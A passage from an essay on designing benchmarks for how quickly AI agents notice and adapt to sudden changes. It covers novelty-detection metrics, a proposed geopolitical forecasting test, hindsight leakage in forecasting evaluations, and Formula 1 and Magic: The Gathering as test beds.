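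The change must come at an unpredictable time. *Making predictions in a changing world*, a review of research on learning, points out that an environment can change constantly and still leave nothing new to learn, as with the phases of the moon. If every trial changes after the fifth task, developers can build an agent that starts exploring on the sixth. *NovPhy* put between one and 40 normal tasks before the change. In ReScopeBench, the first change comes between the fifth and the 13th task, and some series have two or three changes.

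Some trials should contain no change at all, because otherwise false alarms can improve a detection score. SAIL-ON counted a trial as correctly detected if the agent raised no alarm before the change and at least one after it. Imagine an alarm that ignores the game and goes off at random on 5% of tasks. With five tasks before the change and 20 after it, this alarm gets a trial right with probability

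0.95⁵ × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.50

In 25 tasks without a change, the detector would raise at least one false alarm 72% of the time. When Musliner and colleagues removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent, the agent's false alarms fell, but so did its detection score. They concluded that false alarms help in an evaluation with too many changes.

Average delay can also mislead, because SAIL-ON calculated it only from trials in which the program correctly detected the change. When *NovPhy* altered the game's environment, a crude program called Pig Shooter had an average delay of 2.5 tasks, compared with 4.75 for a better program, Datalab. But Pig Shooter detected only 1% of the changes, while Datalab detected 44%.

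An agent can detect a change and be right not to act on it. Musliner and colleagues describe a crafting game in which a new tool, an axe, reduces the effort of cutting down trees. An agent that already has an axe should use it. But making one takes more effort than it can save in a single game, so an agent that has only the recipe should carry on as before. If the evaluator rewards any visible change of strategy, that agent loses points for making the right choice.

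A sound test also needs a human baseline, which AGNI lacked. *NovPhy* tested 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players. They usually noticed a change on the first affected task. On seven of the eight kinds of change, their average pass rate was higher than that of any of the 11 programs, even though people had only four tasks to adapt and the programs had 40. However, the procedure somewhat favored people, because the researchers asked them after every task whether they had noticed anything new, which prompted them to look for changes. The programs also predate language-model agents, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

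To compare models, a test needs to give every agent the same harness, memory and budget, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

### A test for geopolitics

A test of how many hours a forecaster needs to react to a surprise, which the existing forecasting studies don't measure, could work like this:

1. The organisers choose 100 pairs of rival states and ask whether each pair's forces will exchange fire in the next 30 days. The 30 days start again with every forecast, so the probability doesn't fall merely because a deadline is approaching.
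2. A program saves news articles as they appear and records when it collected them. Agents can read only what the program had collected by the time of each forecast.
3. Each agent forecasts every pair every six hours, with the same harness, notes and budget. Human forecasters do the same for some of the pairs.
4. Before the test starts, the organisers publish a rule for identifying breaks, such as a pair's first exchange of fire in at least a year. The clock starts with the first report in the archive. The rule makes no use of forecasts or market prices, because selecting the days on which these moved would leave out any break that everyone missed.
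5. For each break, the organisers find a quiet period in which another pair had received similarly alarming coverage but no exchange of fire followed. They fix the matching rule in advance too.
6. After a break, recovery time is the number of hours until the agent's forecast is within ten points of what the same model says when a note confirms the exchange. The organisers also calculate Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

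The quiet periods are meant to catch agents that react to everything. Suppose two agents start at 5%. One jumps to 80% at the first report of shooting, and the other waits 24 hours for confirmation before doing the same. The organisers average the Brier scores of the eight forecasts made over the 48 hours after the report, and lower is better. If the report is true and more fighting follows, the jumpy agent scores 0.04 and the cautious one 0.36. If another report is false and no fighting follows, the jumpy agent stays at 80% and scores 0.64, while the cautious one never moves and scores almost exactly 0. Averaged over one true and one false report, the cautious agent does better, with 0.18 against 0.34.

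The winner therefore depends on how many false reports there are for each true one, and the organisers' choice of one quiet period per break may not match the real ratio. Publishing reaction times and false alarms separately would be better. A government that wants an early warning may accept several false alarms for each real one, while a company that moves its staff out of the country after every alarm probably won't.

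### Hindsight, slow results and few breaks

The quickest way to test how fast a model adapts is to replay old news, but the model may already know what happened. Telling it to forget doesn't solve this because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the simulated date. The paper's method breaks a model's explanation into single claims, checks the date of each, and bases the forecast only on those that were knowable at the time. This reduces the influence of later knowledge, although a model that remembers the outcome might still select true claims that point to it.

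The news archive can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to the search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The search engine's ranking therefore reflected an event from after the cutoff. An archive built as news is published avoids this problem, provided that the search program is also frozen.

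The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions a question on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, from a set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. It could resolve that early only if the answer was yes, so a forecaster who knew how the set was put together could answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan. The test above would have the same problem if agents had to forecast only the pairs that later had a break, so they must forecast all 100.

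*The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends strict publication cutoffs, gaps between training and test periods, and explanations that cite only evidence published before the decision. The cleanest solution is to use events that happened after every model's knowledge cutoff, as Li and colleagues did with the 2026 war. They suggest that later studies can use their record of the models' reasoning as a snapshot free of hindsight. But the same questions will be useless for testing a future model whose training data covers the war.

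A live test avoids hindsight but takes months or years. The organisers could measure reaction times within days of a break, but they would have to wait at least 30 days to find out whether each reaction was right, and much longer to collect enough breaks. By then, developers may have replaced most of the models. Something is also likely to go wrong during such a long test, such as a search tool failing for a day. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), drawing on an experiment in which an agent published an iPhone app, recommends practice runs, monitoring in real time, and publishing the logs, the costs and any human intervention. Outsiders could then use the published records to check whether a late reaction was due to the agent or to a failed tool.

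The shortage of breaks is the hardest problem. Suppose the difference between two agents' reaction times varies from break to break with a standard deviation of 24 hours. With ten breaks, the margin of error on the average difference is about 17 hours. Reducing it to five hours would take about 90 independent breaks, and breaks often aren't independent, since one war can set off fighting between several pairs of states in the same week. The organisers could include smaller events, such as border closures and dismissed ministers, which are much more common, but an agent that reacts well to these may not react well to an invasion.

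### Racing cars and trading cards

Some other fields change often and produce clear results sooner. In a proposal at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* suggests Formula 1 motor racing and the card game Magic: The Gathering as test beds. It points out that experts in both fields compete with each other and independently produce work that anyone can observe, so evaluators can compare a model's ideas with the experts' own.

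In the Formula 1 test, models suggested design ideas for the 2026 cars, and the researchers compared these with 40 real innovations that appeared before the season. The best model, GPT-5.2, matched ten of them but made 166 suggestions across its runs. In the Magic test, models built decks from a recently updated pool of cards, and the researchers compared them with 19 decks from a professional tournament. The best deck, from Gemini 3 Flash, included five of the seven new cards in the deck that came third. Across all 108 decks, the cards models chose most often tended to be the ones professionals used most (a correlation of 0.74). The researchers conclude that models generate many ideas but are bad at selecting the good ones.

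These tests measure originality rather than speed. Matching the experts is also an imperfect standard, because a brilliant deck that no professional thought of would get no credit. But the card game could fairly easily become a test of adaptation. On the day new cards come out, each agent would get the list and build a deck, then revise it daily as results from other players' games came in. A control group of agents would do the same with the old cards. The decks could play each other in simulation, so the organisers would know within hours how good each one was, and they could run the test again when the next set of cards came out.
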